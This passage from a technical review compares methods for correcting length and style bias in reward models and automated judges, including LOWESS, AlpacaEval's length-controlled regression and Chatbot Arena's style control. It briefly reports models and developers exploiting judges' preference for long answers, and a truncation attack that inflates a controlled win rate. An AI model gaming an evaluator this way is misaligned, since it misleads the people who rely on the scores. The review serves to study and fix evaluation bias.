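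This protection slightly changes what the curve estimates. If a minority of responses at some length score very low, perhaps because they are refusals, LOWESS follows the typical score at that length rather than the mean. The documentation of statsmodels, the Python library that Huang and colleagues used, recommends the reweighting mainly for noise with extremely heavy tails. Each round of reweighting takes about as long as the original fit.

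Like the local average, LOWESS adapts to the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the fitted lines, the residuals and their median by ten, so the weights stay the same and the corrected scores keep their order.

Huang and colleagues also tried applying the length penalty first and LOWESS afterwards. In theory, adding the penalty changes nothing. A local line fits a straight trend exactly, so if we subtract α · c from every score, the LOWESS curve also falls by α · c and the residuals stay the same. Yet they report an average gain of 3.11 points for the combination, the figure in their abstract, and 2.93 for LOWESS alone. The code probably differs somewhere from the published description, and the additional 0.18 points are not good evidence for combining the two methods.

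### The default bandwidth and the running time

Huang and colleagues set f = 0.9 for RewardBench, which has 5,970 responses, so each line uses 5,373 of them. They chose this wide window because some lengths have few examples. For the larger AlpacaEval and DPO data sets, they say they kept the statsmodels default bandwidth, which they give as 1/3.

The default bandwidth in statsmodels is 2/3, according to its documentation and that of the development version. *Source code for statsmodels.nonparametric.smoothers_lowess*, by Jordan-Squire, Vogel and Perktold, shows the same default in an older release. The documentation uses 1/3 only in its examples. The researchers either set 1/3 themselves and mistook it for the default, or left the setting alone and ran the method at 2/3. With the 300,000 responses in the DPO data, each line would be fitted to 100,000 neighbours at 1/3 or 200,000 at 2/3.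 Anyone repeating the work should set the bandwidth explicitly.

The reported running time for those 300,000 responses is 30 seconds on one CPU. A direct implementation could hardly be that fast. With f = 1/3, it would fit 300,000 lines through 100,000 points each, or 30 billion weighted points in a single pass, and three repetitions require three more passes. According to TIBCO's documentation of the lowess function for the R language, execution time grows with the square of the number of points.

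Many responses have the same length in characters, which can greatly reduce the computation. TIBCO's version fits one line for all points with identical values, so if 300,000 responses had 5,000 distinct lengths, it would do 60 times less work. The statsmodels function also has a delta setting that fits lines only at intervals and interpolates between them. The documentation suggests an interval of 1% of the range, which would leave roughly a hundred lines to fit. The 30 seconds do not include running the reward model on every response to get the raw scores, which usually requires a GPU.

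### Sensitivity to bandwidth and sample size

Huang and colleagues repeated the RewardBench experiment with ten bandwidths. The table gives the change in RewardBench score, in points, over the 33 reward models for six of those bandwidths.

| Bandwidth f | Average | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.68 | 10.09 | −2.45 |
| 0.3 | 2.83 | 9.77 | −2.22 |
| 0.5 | 2.90 | 9.55 | −1.39 |
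| 0.7 | 2.97 | 9.23 | −1.17 |
| 0.9 | 2.93 | 9.01 | −1.03 |
| 1.0 | 2.74 | 8.79 | −1.01 |

Changing the window's width barely affects the average, so the confusion about the default would matter little on this benchmark. The extremes vary more, with a narrow window producing both the largest gain and the largest loss, probably because the curve follows chance variation in the scores as well as the bias. A wide window is safer for a reward model that nobody has tested with the correction.

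These results also suggest that the fine shape of the curve matters little on RewardBench. A curve that can bend every few hundred characters does no better than one that draws on nearly all the data at every point, and the standardised length penalty, a straight line, comes within 0.2 points of LOWESS. Most of the benefit seems to come from matching the overall slope to the scale of the reward model. A more flexible curve may help more on data with a wider range of lengths.

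To test smaller batches, the researchers drew ten random subsets of each size from the 2,985 RewardBench pairs, and fitted and evaluated the correction on the same subset each time. The gains below are in points of plain accuracy, which is not directly comparable with the RewardBench score, an average over four categories.

| Share of pairs | Approximate number of pairs | Gain, local average | Gain, LOWESS |
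|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | −0.10 | 1.31 |
| 5% | 149 | 0.34 | 2.42 |
| 10% | 299 | 0.76 | 2.28 |
| 20% | 597 | 1.52 | 2.40 |
| 50% | 1,493 | 1.71 | 2.35 |

LOWESS reaches its full gain with about 150 pairs, or 300 responses, while the local average needs several times as many. At the smallest sample size, many of the local average's windows must contain fewer than ten responses, and the rule for sparse windows leaves the affected pairs uncorrected.

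A few hundred responses are therefore enough to correct those same responses. The experiment does not test whether a curve fitted to 300 responses would also work on new ones, because it applied each curve only to the subset used to fit it.

### Correcting formatting as well as length

The same estimators work for any feature a program can measure. To correct for formatting, Huang and colleagues set c to the number of headers, lists and bold passages in a response's markdown. The average gain on RewardBench was 1.81 points with the local average and 1.86 with LOWESS, compared with 2.93 for correcting for length with LOWESS.

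Markdown counts can cause a problem that lengths do not, because many responses contain no markdown. If the share of such responses in the batch exceeds f, all the nearest neighbours of an unformatted response have a count of zero. An implementation then cannot fit a slope through them and has to use their average score instead.

Correcting for two features at once requires a surface instead of a curve. Cleveland and Devlin (1988) developed local regression for several variables, but the statsmodels function accepts only one, so this takes other code. Huang and colleagues standardised length and the markdown count so that neither dominated, and measured how close two responses were by the Euclidean distance:

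distance = √( (difference in length)² + (difference in markdown count)² )

The rest of the procedure is the same as before. The average gain was 2.58 points, more than for markdown alone but less than for length alone.

They suggest two reasons. The method does not account for a possible correlation between length and markdown, since longer responses tend to have more headers and lists. The distance also gives one standard deviation of length the same weight as one of markdown, although the reward model may respond much more strongly to one than the other.

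Because length and formatting are correlated, the joint gain is smaller than 4.79, the sum of the separate gains of 2.93 and 1.86. If longer responses contain most of the formatting, the length correction already removes much of the reward for it. But this overlap alone would leave the joint gain at or above 2.93, so the drop to 2.58 needs another explanation. One possibility is the choice of distance. Another is that responses are spread more thinly over a surface than along a line, which makes each local estimate less precise. Good formatting may also accompany good answers in some RewardBench categories, in which case the extra correction removes some real quality.

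### One batch for fitting and correcting

In all their experiments, Huang and colleagues fitted the curve to the same responses that they then corrected. The fit uses no labels, so the correct answers cannot leak into the result. But each response's corrected score then depends on the other responses in the batch. Adding a weak language model that writes long, poor answers lowers the curve at high lengths, which raises the corrected scores of every other model's long answers even though those answers are unchanged.

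Subtracting a fitted curve from the data used to fit it almost guarantees a low correlation between length and corrected score, so a low correlation should not count as a success of the method. After LOWESS, the average absolute correlation over the 33 reward models fell from 0.293 to 0.023. The length penalty, which involves no fitting, reduced it to 0.209.

A single new response cannot be corrected on its own, because in a batch of one the average score is the response's own score and the corrected score is always zero. To score responses as they arrive, a developer has to fit the curve on an earlier batch, store it and read off its value at each new response's length. The statsmodels function can evaluate the curve at new points, but not when the delta setting is used. The stored curve is reliable only if the new responses resemble the old ones in length, subject and quality. Labelling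 data for DPO avoids this problem because all the responses exist before training starts, which is one reason Huang and colleagues chose DPO for their training experiments.

In the slides for their conference talk, Huang and colleagues recommend the method even for unbiased reward models, since "there is no harm to use it". They cite as evidence that the correction reversed few RewardBench preferences when a reward model's scores had little correlation with length. Subtracting a flat curve changes no preferences, but if the long responses in the batch are better than the short ones, even a perfect reward model's scores rise with length, and the correction does harm.

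### Pooling responses to different prompts

The curve is fitted to pooled responses to many prompts. Training leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, and differences between these constants can look like a length bias in the pooled fit.

Suppose a batch contains recipe requests, whose responses are about 500 characters long and score 1.0 on average, and proof requests, whose responses are about 1,500 characters long and score 2.2 on average. Suppose also that length has no effect on the score among responses to the same prompt. The local averages are still 1.0 and 2.2, as in the example with responses A and B. If A and B answer the same prompt, the correction lowers A's margin over B by 1.2 points and puts B ahead, although there is no length bias to remove.

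Comparing responses within each prompt would avoid this. If the bias is a constant rate k per character, we can subtract the prompt's average from both the score and the length:

r − r̄ = (r* − r̄*) + k · (c − c̄)

The bars denote averages over the responses to one prompt. The prompt's constant appears in both r and r̄, so it cancels in r − r̄. Five responses are too few to estimate k for a single prompt, but the differences from 60,000 prompts can go into one regression. A curved bias is harder to estimate this way, because the differences no longer depend on c − c̄ alone.

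Huang and colleagues fitted margins directly in one experiment, with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 compared a model's answer with a baseline answer to the same prompt and gave a probability p that the model's answer was better. They converted this into a margin with the inverse of the logistic function, log(p / (1 − p)), so a probability of 73% becomes a margin of about 1. They then used locally weighted regression to predict the margin from the difference in length between the two answers, and subtracted the prediction. Constants that depend only on the prompt cancel in the margin, but the method assumes that 500 extra characters have the same effect on a 200-character answer as on a 2,000-character one.

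## Regression control for automated judges

The automated judge in a benchmark such as AlpacaEval is a language model that picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. It is often a commercial model that outsiders can't retrain. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses logistic regression to correct the judge's verdicts for answer length.

AlpacaEval's judge and its baseline model are both versions of GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to the baseline's. The benchmark's developers did not correct for length at first, because human annotators showed a similar preference for long answers. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, they found that models could exploit the judge's preference in ways that would probably not work on people.

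### The three terms

The regression predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the difference in length and the instruction:

P(judge prefers m's answer to b's) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · g_x )

Here m is the model under evaluation, b is the baseline, and x is the instruction. As in the Bradley-Terry model, σ converts a sum into a probability.

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, measures how much the judge favours the model's answers for reasons other than length or the particular instruction.

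In the length term, Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The coefficient φ_m measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The function tanh is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. If s is 800 characters, an answer 400 characters longer than the baseline's adds 0.46 · φ_m, one 800 longer adds 0.76 · φ_m, and one 1,600 longer adds 0.96 · φ_m. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expect extra length to have strongly diminishing returns.

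The instruction term accounts for differences in how hard instructions are for the baseline, which may, for example, be much better at coding than at other tasks. The difficulty g_x does not depend on the model under evaluation, but including it explains some of the variation in the verdicts and makes the other estimates more precise.

The first stage of the fit is a joint regression over all models, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1, which estimates the difficulty of each instruction. The second stage keeps those difficulties and fits the other coefficients separately for each model. Adding a model to the leaderboard therefore leaves existing results unchanged, whereas adding one to a pooled batch of reward-model scores can change every model's correction.

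The equation also preserves two properties of a win rate. If the baseline is compared with itself, all three terms are zero and the result is 50%. If the two models swap places, every term changes sign, so their win rates still add up to 100%.

### Setting the length term to zero

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues drop the length term and average the predictions over the instructions:

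length-controlled win rate = 100 · average over x of σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · g_x )

The length term is zero when Δ = 0, so dropping it gives the prediction for answers of equal length. Suppose a model has a model term of −0.5 and a φ_m of 1.0, and all its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we ignore the instruction term, the sum is −0.5 + 0.76 = 0.26, which gives a win rate of 57%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.5 and the win rate is 38%, so the model appeared to beat the baseline only because its answers were longer.

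In the language of causal inference, length is a mediator, a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. Replacing the baseline with another model changes the content of the answers, which affects the verdict directly. It also changes their length, which affects the verdict indirectly. The raw win rate combines the two effects. A controlled direct effect is the effect that remains when the mediator stays at a fixed value, in this case a length difference of zero. Since the baseline wins half of its comparisons with itself, this effect is the length-controlled win rate minus 50 points. (Shinoda and colleagues borrow the same causal idea for their edits to neurons inside a reward model.)

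A regression recovers the direct effect of length only if no unmeasured property influences both an answer's length and the verdict. If a model works through difficult questions step by step, its answers to them become longer and better, and the regression attributes some of the improvement to length. This is a weaker form of the independence assumption because the model term already accounts for each model's average quality, so the assumption concerns only differences among answers from the same model.

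### Why the length coefficient is regularised

A developer could violate that assumption on purpose by taking a weak model and cutting all its answers to a few characters, except those that are about as long as the baseline's and much better. The short answers would then lose and the full-length ones would win, so an ordinary regression would attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length.

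Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's outputs. The doctored answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but length control without any safeguard raised it to 25.9%. They then added a penalty on large values of φ_m to the fitting objective, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first and only the remainder to length. The penalty reduced the win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. The penalty is weak, and they report that its effect on unmanipulated models was imperceptible.

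### Results on the 2024 leaderboard

To test how easily a developer could manipulate the measure, Dubois and colleagues asked six models to answer as usual, as concisely as possible, and in as much detail as possible. The table gives win rates for four of the models in per cent, with the raw figure before the slash and the length-controlled figure after it.

| Model | Concise | Usual | Detailed |
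|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 / 21.6 | 15.8 / 30.2 | 23.2 / 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 23.0 | 18.3 / 23.7 | 24.6 / 23.2 |

The normalised standard deviation across the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%, but the improvement was uneven. After the correction, Mixtral's win rate hardly varied across the prompts, while the older GPT-4's still varied by 12 points, compared with 14 before. Some of that variation may be legitimate, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful.

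The correction also changed the March 2024 leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose 20 places. The largest losses were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues see this as consistent with open models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias.

They then compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, which are based on human votes. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement is plausible but not firmly established. Two simpler corrections did almost as well. One, called length-balanced, averages the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones. The other, length-normalised, divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

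| Measure | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Spread across prompts | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The study gives the raw spread as 25% in its text and 26% in this comparison. The length-normalised measure resists truncation better than the regression does. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression because it performed slightly better on the other two criteria and its result still behaves like a win rate.

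Length control raised the judge's correlation with human rankings on the leaderboard, but Hu and colleagues found that it moved the judge up to 24 points away from human votes. The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Hu and colleagues gave a single model different instructions, so its longer answers usually contained more information. The leaderboard compares many models, some of which may write at length without saying more. Length control can improve the ranking of such models and still give a wrong estimate of how much people value detail from any one of them.

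### How it differs from subtracting a bias term

The regression requires the model and instruction behind each answer, as well as hundreds of verdicts per model. Huang and colleagues' correction for reward models requires only scores and lengths. The extra information gives some protection against overcorrection. If a strong model writes long answers, a curve fitted to pooled scores includes part of the model's strength in its estimate of length bias. In the regression, the model term can absorb that strength, and φ_m depends on how the verdicts vary with length within the model's own answers.

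The method corrects a model's average but cannot correct the score of a single response. Once the length term is removed, the prediction depends only on the model and the instruction, so two answers from the same model to the same instruction get the same corrected probability, even if one is right and the other wrong. This is harmless on a leaderboard, but it makes the corrected probabilities useless for best-of-N or for labelling DPO pairs.

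One could instead subtract φ_m · tanh(Δ / s) from the log-odds of each verdict, much as Huang and colleagues subtracted a fitted curve. This would keep whatever was particular to that answer. Dubois and colleagues suggest that their approach could be used in RLHF, but leave this to future work.

### Models that never write short answers

Estimating how a model would do at the baseline's length requires answers from the model of about that length. In causal inference, this requirement is called positivity. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) objects that AlpacaEval never checks it. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, the regression still produces a length-controlled win rate, but the number is an extrapolation.

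If every answer is more than two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the value of tanh lies between 0.96 and 1 for all of them. The length term is then nearly constant, and the regression cannot separate its effect from that of the model term. Because φ_m is penalised, the fit favours attributing the effect to the model term. A bonus for length would then remain in the length-controlled win rate as apparent quality.

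In the same paper, fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a data set called Stronger Preferred made its answers 1,883 characters longer on average. The model's length-controlled win rate seemed disproportionately high compared with its result on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known correct answers, where its score rose only from 41.45 to 43.90. A failure of positivity would explain the discrepancy, but the paper did not test this, and the two benchmarks also measure different abilities.

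When a model's answers don't overlap in length with those they are compared against, one proposed remedy is to prompt the model for shorter or longer answers until they do. Dubois and colleagues used prompts for concise and detailed answers, but to test the measure rather than to fit it. One weakness of the remedy is that a model told to be brief may write worse answers than it would if brevity were its normal style.

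### Length instructions

Researchers at Meta and New York University found that changing the length of a model's responses could still change its length-controlled win rate. For *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), they trained a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits and varied the limits on the AlpacaEval instructions. The length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, and at the best setting the model scored about as well as the larger Mistral Medium.

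Very tight length limits probably made some answers worse, and a sound measure should give those answers lower scores. The result therefore doesn't prove that 6 points of length bias remain. But a developer can search for the length that scores best, even though length control was supposed to make that pointless.

More fundamentally, the researchers object that many instructions have no correct length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on who is asking and on what device. Comparing answers at the baseline's length is therefore an arbitrary choice, which Dubois and colleagues list among their simplifying assumptions.

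The alternative is to put a word limit in each prompt. The Meta and New York University researchers set it to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. An answer over the limit loses automatically, and the judge compares the others as usual. Padding can't help under this rule, but the test also measures how well models follow word limits. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit in 49.3% of cases.

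### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to its users' votes. In August 2024, the group that then ran it added formatting and length to that regression. LMSYS, in *Does style matter?* (2024), models the probability that answer A wins as

P(A wins) = σ( β_A − β_B + Σ_k w_k · z_k )

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and the sum runs over four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each z_k is a normalised version of

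(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the lengths makes it relative. Before normalisation, the relative difference is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. AlpacaEval's length term has the same value in both cases because the gap is 20 tokens in each.

All models share the style coefficients w_k, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate φ_m for each model. Sharing them eases the positivity problem, because the length effect for a model that always writes long answers can be estimated from other models' battles. It also requires assuming that length has the same effect on votes for every model.

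LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features and with subsets of them:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has the largest effect. If the normalisation gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, then between two equally strong models, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added to the regression, so most of the apparent preference for lists is a preference for the longer answers that contain them. Correcting for one feature at a time cannot separate the effects of correlated features as a joint regression can.

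When the regression included all four features, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational. A step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better, and the regression would then attribute part of its value to style. The group planned randomised trials to address this.

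AlpacaEval's length control adjusts the verdicts of an automated judge that stands in for people, while style control adjusts human votes. If voters like headers because they make an answer easier to read, the style-controlled ranking leaves out something voters value. It also follows that the human ranking Dubois and colleagues used to check their method had its own length preference.

### Controls in 2025 and 2026

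Regression control has since become routine in such rankings. Training research still uses the length-controlled win rate. For example, *SP^2DPO* (2026) follows the official protocol. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes a style-control method for a rival leaderboard based on user preferences.

Chatbot Arena became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. LMArena published its leaderboard code as an open-source package, which includes the regression with extra features. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model partly because such features are easy to add, according to its *FAQ*. According to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker, style control was the default view of the text ranking in October 2026.

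LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the list of features with the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. LMArena again warns that a positive tone may be correlated with better answers.

Style control does not suit every task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the company switched its search leaderboard back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by default. Style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and Arena wanted to study these effects first. A length coefficient estimated on one kind of prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

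In May 2026, Arena used the same technique on two biases unrelated to writing style. It had begun to turn 10% of its one-to-one chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. In these battles, users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena added one feature to the regression for each bias. These biases are easier to correct than length bias, because the side of the screen an answer appears on does not affect its quality.

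## Measured effects on accuracy, rankings and trained models

Huang and colleagues tested their correction on three uses of reward models: picking the better of two responses, ranking language models, and labelling data for DPO. They took the reward models from the public leaderboard of August 2024 and found that the correction improved results in all three tests. Other groups have since found smaller gains and some losses.

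### Accuracy on RewardBench

The RewardBench test covered 33 ordinary reward models with published scores and better-than-chance accuracy. The average gain was 2.93 points for LOWESS and 3.11 for the length penalty followed by LOWESS. Five models got worse with LOWESS alone and four with the combination, but none lost more than about one point. With the combination, nine models scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo acting as a judge. The gains were smaller for the 46 DPO-based models, averaging 1.60 points for LOWESS and 1.68 for the combination.

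Models with a stronger preference for long responses tended to gain more. The Spearman correlation between a model's length preference and its gain was 0.47 for the whole benchmark and 0.76 for Chat Hard. We would expect this if the correction removed a real bias, but the right response on RewardBench is also usually the shorter one, especially in Chat Hard, so any change that favours shorter responses tends to raise a model's score. Chat Hard makes up a quarter of the total, so a 10-point gain there alone adds 2.5 points to the RewardBench score.

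In April 2026, Shinoda and colleagues published a comparison of the length penalty and LOWESS on two reward models. They used FsfairX, which Huang and colleagues had also used, and a GRM model with 2 billion parameters, smaller than the GRM models in the earlier study. Both corrections were baselines for their own method, which edits neurons inside the network. The table shows accuracy in per cent for all pairs, for pairs in which the right response was longer, and for pairs in which it was shorter.

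| Reward model | Correction | All pairs | Right one longer | Right one shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 86.68 | 95.14 | 77.93 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 89.67 | 93.45 | 85.12 |
| FsfairX | LOWESS | 90.08 | 93.45 | 85.95 |
| GRM-2B | None | 88.96 | 89.94 | 89.34 |
| GRM-2B | Length penalty | 89.13 | 88.14 | 90.99 |
| GRM-2B | LOWESS | 88.71 | 90.62 | 88.35 |

For FsfairX, the results agree with the original study. LOWESS lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs where the longer response was right and raised it by 8.0 points on pairs where the shorter one was right. It also helped with features it did not target. In pairs where the right response had fewer paragraphs than the wrong one, accuracy rose from 75.63% to 87.04%, presumably because longer responses tend to have more paragraphs.

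GRM-2B was about equally accurate whether the longer or the shorter response was right, so it had little length bias to remove. LOWESS still shifted it in the wrong direction, making it slightly more accurate when the longer response was right and slightly less accurate when the shorter one was. The independence assumption fails here on a small scale, because an accurate reward model's scores should fall slightly with length on RewardBench, and LOWESS flattens that trend.

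Zhao and colleagues used test data in which the longer answer is preferred more often, the opposite of RewardBench. Their 5,000 comparisons come from Anthropic's HH data, a collection of human choices between assistant answers, and people preferred the longer answer in 58% of them. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would be right 58% of the time on this data, but only about 40% of the time on RewardBench. A fixed length penalty raised accuracy from 70.14% to 70.45% for a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 66.42% to 67.31% for one built on Gemma-2-9B. Zhao and colleagues did not test LOWESS, and their models and training data differ from those in the other studies, but their results are still a reason not to assume that a 3-point gain on RewardBench would be as large on other data.

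### A reversed preference on RM-Bench

RM-Bench is a better test of whether a correction has removed a preference for style. A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate on the Easy split, where the right answer has the richer style, and on the Hard split, where the wrong answer does. Shinoda and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
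|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.43 | 75.74 | 49.82 | 71.33 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.39 | 77.11 | 59.55 | 73.02 |
| FsfairX | LOWESS | 59.64 | 74.13 | 80.07 | 71.28 |
| GRM-2B | None | 86.68 | 71.47 | 45.68 | 67.95 |
| GRM-2B | Length penalty | 84.00 | 71.56 | 51.25 | 68.94 |
| GRM-2B | LOWESS | 69.52 | 70.20 | 66.96 | 68.89 |

Without correction, FsfairX was 38.6 points more accurate on the Easy split than on the Hard split, so it strongly favoured the richer style. After LOWESS correction, it was 20.4 points more accurate on Hard than on Easy, so the preference had reversed and was about half as large. The corrected model favours the plainer, shorter answer and often scores it higher even when that answer is wrong. Removing the original preference without reversing it would have brought accuracy on both splits somewhere near the 75% of the Normal split.

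FsfairX lost 28.8 points on Easy and gained 30.3 on Hard, but its overall accuracy, which averages the three splits, barely changed, going from 71.33% to 71.28%. A paper that reported only the Hard split could present the same result as a 30-point gain.

The correction worked much better on GRM-2B. It shrank the gap between the Easy and Hard splits from 41.0 points to 2.6 and left all three splits close to 70%, which is almost exactly what a correction should do. Overall accuracy still rose by less than a point, because a loss on Easy offset most of the gain on Hard. The fixed length penalty narrowed the gap for both models without reversing it, and gave FsfairX its best overall accuracy.

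On RewardBench, FsfairX with LOWESS was still more accurate when the right response was longer, so there was no sign of overcorrection. The difference between the two benchmarks may come from the fitted curve, which depends on the batch of responses as well as the reward model. RM-Bench covers several domains. If FsfairX gives higher scores in the domains with longer answers, a curve fitted to all the domains together will be too steep for comparing two answers to the same prompt. Shinoda and colleagues did not test this explanation.

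Retraining can cause the same reversal. As a baseline for its own method, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) retrained a reward model with less weight on pairs in which the chosen response was longer. Accuracy fell by 41 points to 46.3% on the Easy split and rose by 30 points to 72.0% on Hard. The paper matched the strength of the reweighting to its own method instead of tuning it, so a milder reweighting might have avoided the reversal.

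### Correlation with length

LOWESS left almost no correlation between score and length on RewardBench, which Huang and colleagues also count as a success. But the correlation would have been just as low if the trend LOWESS removed had consisted entirely of real differences in quality.

In some data, the correlation between an answer's length and its score mostly reflects real differences in accuracy. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) examined 16,384 sampled answers to reasoning problems, scored by a critic network used in place of a reward model. The average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of the answers to 0.13 for those that reached the length limit, while accuracy fell almost in parallel, from 0.92 to 0.14. Forcing the correlation to zero here would discard much of what makes the score useful. The researchers counted as bias only the trend that remained after accounting for correctness.

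A correlation near zero can also hide a bias that affects every comparison. Two overlapping groups, Fein and colleagues and Lamparth and colleagues, applied the LOWESS correction to five reward models, four of them recent. A language model wrote 64 candidate responses to each AlpacaEval instruction. When the responses to all instructions were pooled, the average absolute correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, which Lamparth and colleagues call a success "by construction". Among responses to the same instruction, the correlation after the correction was negative for all four recent models, and for three of them it was further from zero than before.

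On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the error was in the opposite direction. After the correction, all five models favoured longer solutions to the same problem, and the four recent ones did so more strongly than before. Neither error was visible in the pooled correlation. Users of reward models nearly always compare responses to the same prompt, so it would be more informative to compute the correlation within each prompt and then average it, preferably on responses not used in the fit.

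### Ranking language models

Huang and colleagues ranked 184 language models by comparing each model's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. They used the logistic function to turn each difference in reward score into a probability, then averaged the probabilities to get the model's win rate. They started with the ten best ordinary reward models on RewardBench and checked them for length bias, partly with a set of 17 test pairs. Two had little bias, so the main results cover only the other eight, which were chosen because they needed a correction.

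Huang and colleagues, like Dubois and colleagues before them, tested how easily a language model could change its win rate by writing more or less. The table shows how much the win rates of five language models varied between normal, brief and detailed answers, relative to the size of those rates. Lower figures are better, and each range covers the eight reward models.

| Correction | Variation across prompts |
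|---|---|
| Fixed length penalty | 12.1% to 37.8% |
| AlpacaEval's regression | 9.5% to 18.3% |
| Local average | 8.8% to 12.2% |
| LOWESS | 9.0% to 11.8% |
| Length penalty, then LOWESS | 11.8% to 25.6% |

The local average and LOWESS performed about equally well, and both were more consistent than AlpacaEval's regression. The combination that did best on RewardBench was clearly worse than LOWESS alone, although in theory the two should give the same result.

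The corrected rankings also agreed well with existing ones. The ranking from FsfairX's corrected scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.975 with AlpacaEval's length-controlled leaderboard and 0.951 with the Chatbot Arena ranking of August 2024. Another small reward model, GRM-llama3-8B-distill, reached 0.975 with the Arena ranking of February 2024. Dubois and colleagues had reported 0.98 for GPT-4 with length control, so an open reward model came close to an expensive commercial judge.

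Huang and colleagues also applied LOWESS to GPT-4's verdicts. The resulting ranking matched Chatbot Arena about as well as the ranking from AlpacaEval's regression did, although LOWESS uses less information. This may be their most useful ranking result, because it shows the correction is not limited to reward models.

AlpacaEval's leaderboard and one version of the Arena ranking already correct for length, so agreement with either is weaker evidence for the method than agreement with the unadjusted Arena ranking. Huang and colleagues cite as support that their corrected rankings usually matched the length-adjusted Arena ranking better than the unadjusted one, but almost any length correction would tend to produce that result.

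Accurate rankings are also weak evidence that a reward model judges single comparisons correctly, because each language model's position depends on 805 answers and many individual errors can cancel out. FsfairX ranked models very well after LOWESS correction, but on RM-Bench the same kind of correction left it with a strong preference for short answers.

### Training on corrected labels

For their DPO experiment, Huang and colleagues built each training pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses to a prompt. Compared with uncorrected labels, the full LOWESS correction raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 7 for Gemma-2-9B, and made the models' answers 15% to 24% shorter. The fixed length penalty reached win rates of 48.4% for Llama with GRM labels and 67.5% for Gemma with FsfairX labels, each about 2 points below LOWESS.

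The trained models were also tested on eight standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. DPO lowered the average score, most of all for Gemma with uncorrected FsfairX labels, which fell from 63.69 to 55.28. Both corrections reduced these losses. Most of the benchmarks have known correct answers, so this finding does not depend on a judge's preference for long responses, and it is good evidence that the uncorrected labels did some harm.

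Shinoda and colleagues repeated Huang and colleagues' experiment with the same sampled responses and their own two reward models, and reported the ordinary win rates that the original study had left out. They also used MT-Bench, on which GPT-4o rates answers from 1 to 10. Each cell gives the results with no correction, the length penalty and LOWESS, in that order. Win rates are percentages.

| Language model, reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | MT-Bench |
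|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FsfairX | 37.8 / 44.0 / 43.1 | 49.7 / 46.9 / 47.1 | 7.64 / 7.60 / 7.44 |
| Llama, GRM-2B | 37.5 / 44.5 / 39.8 | 47.5 / 40.2 / 47.6 | 7.45 / 7.29 / 7.58 |
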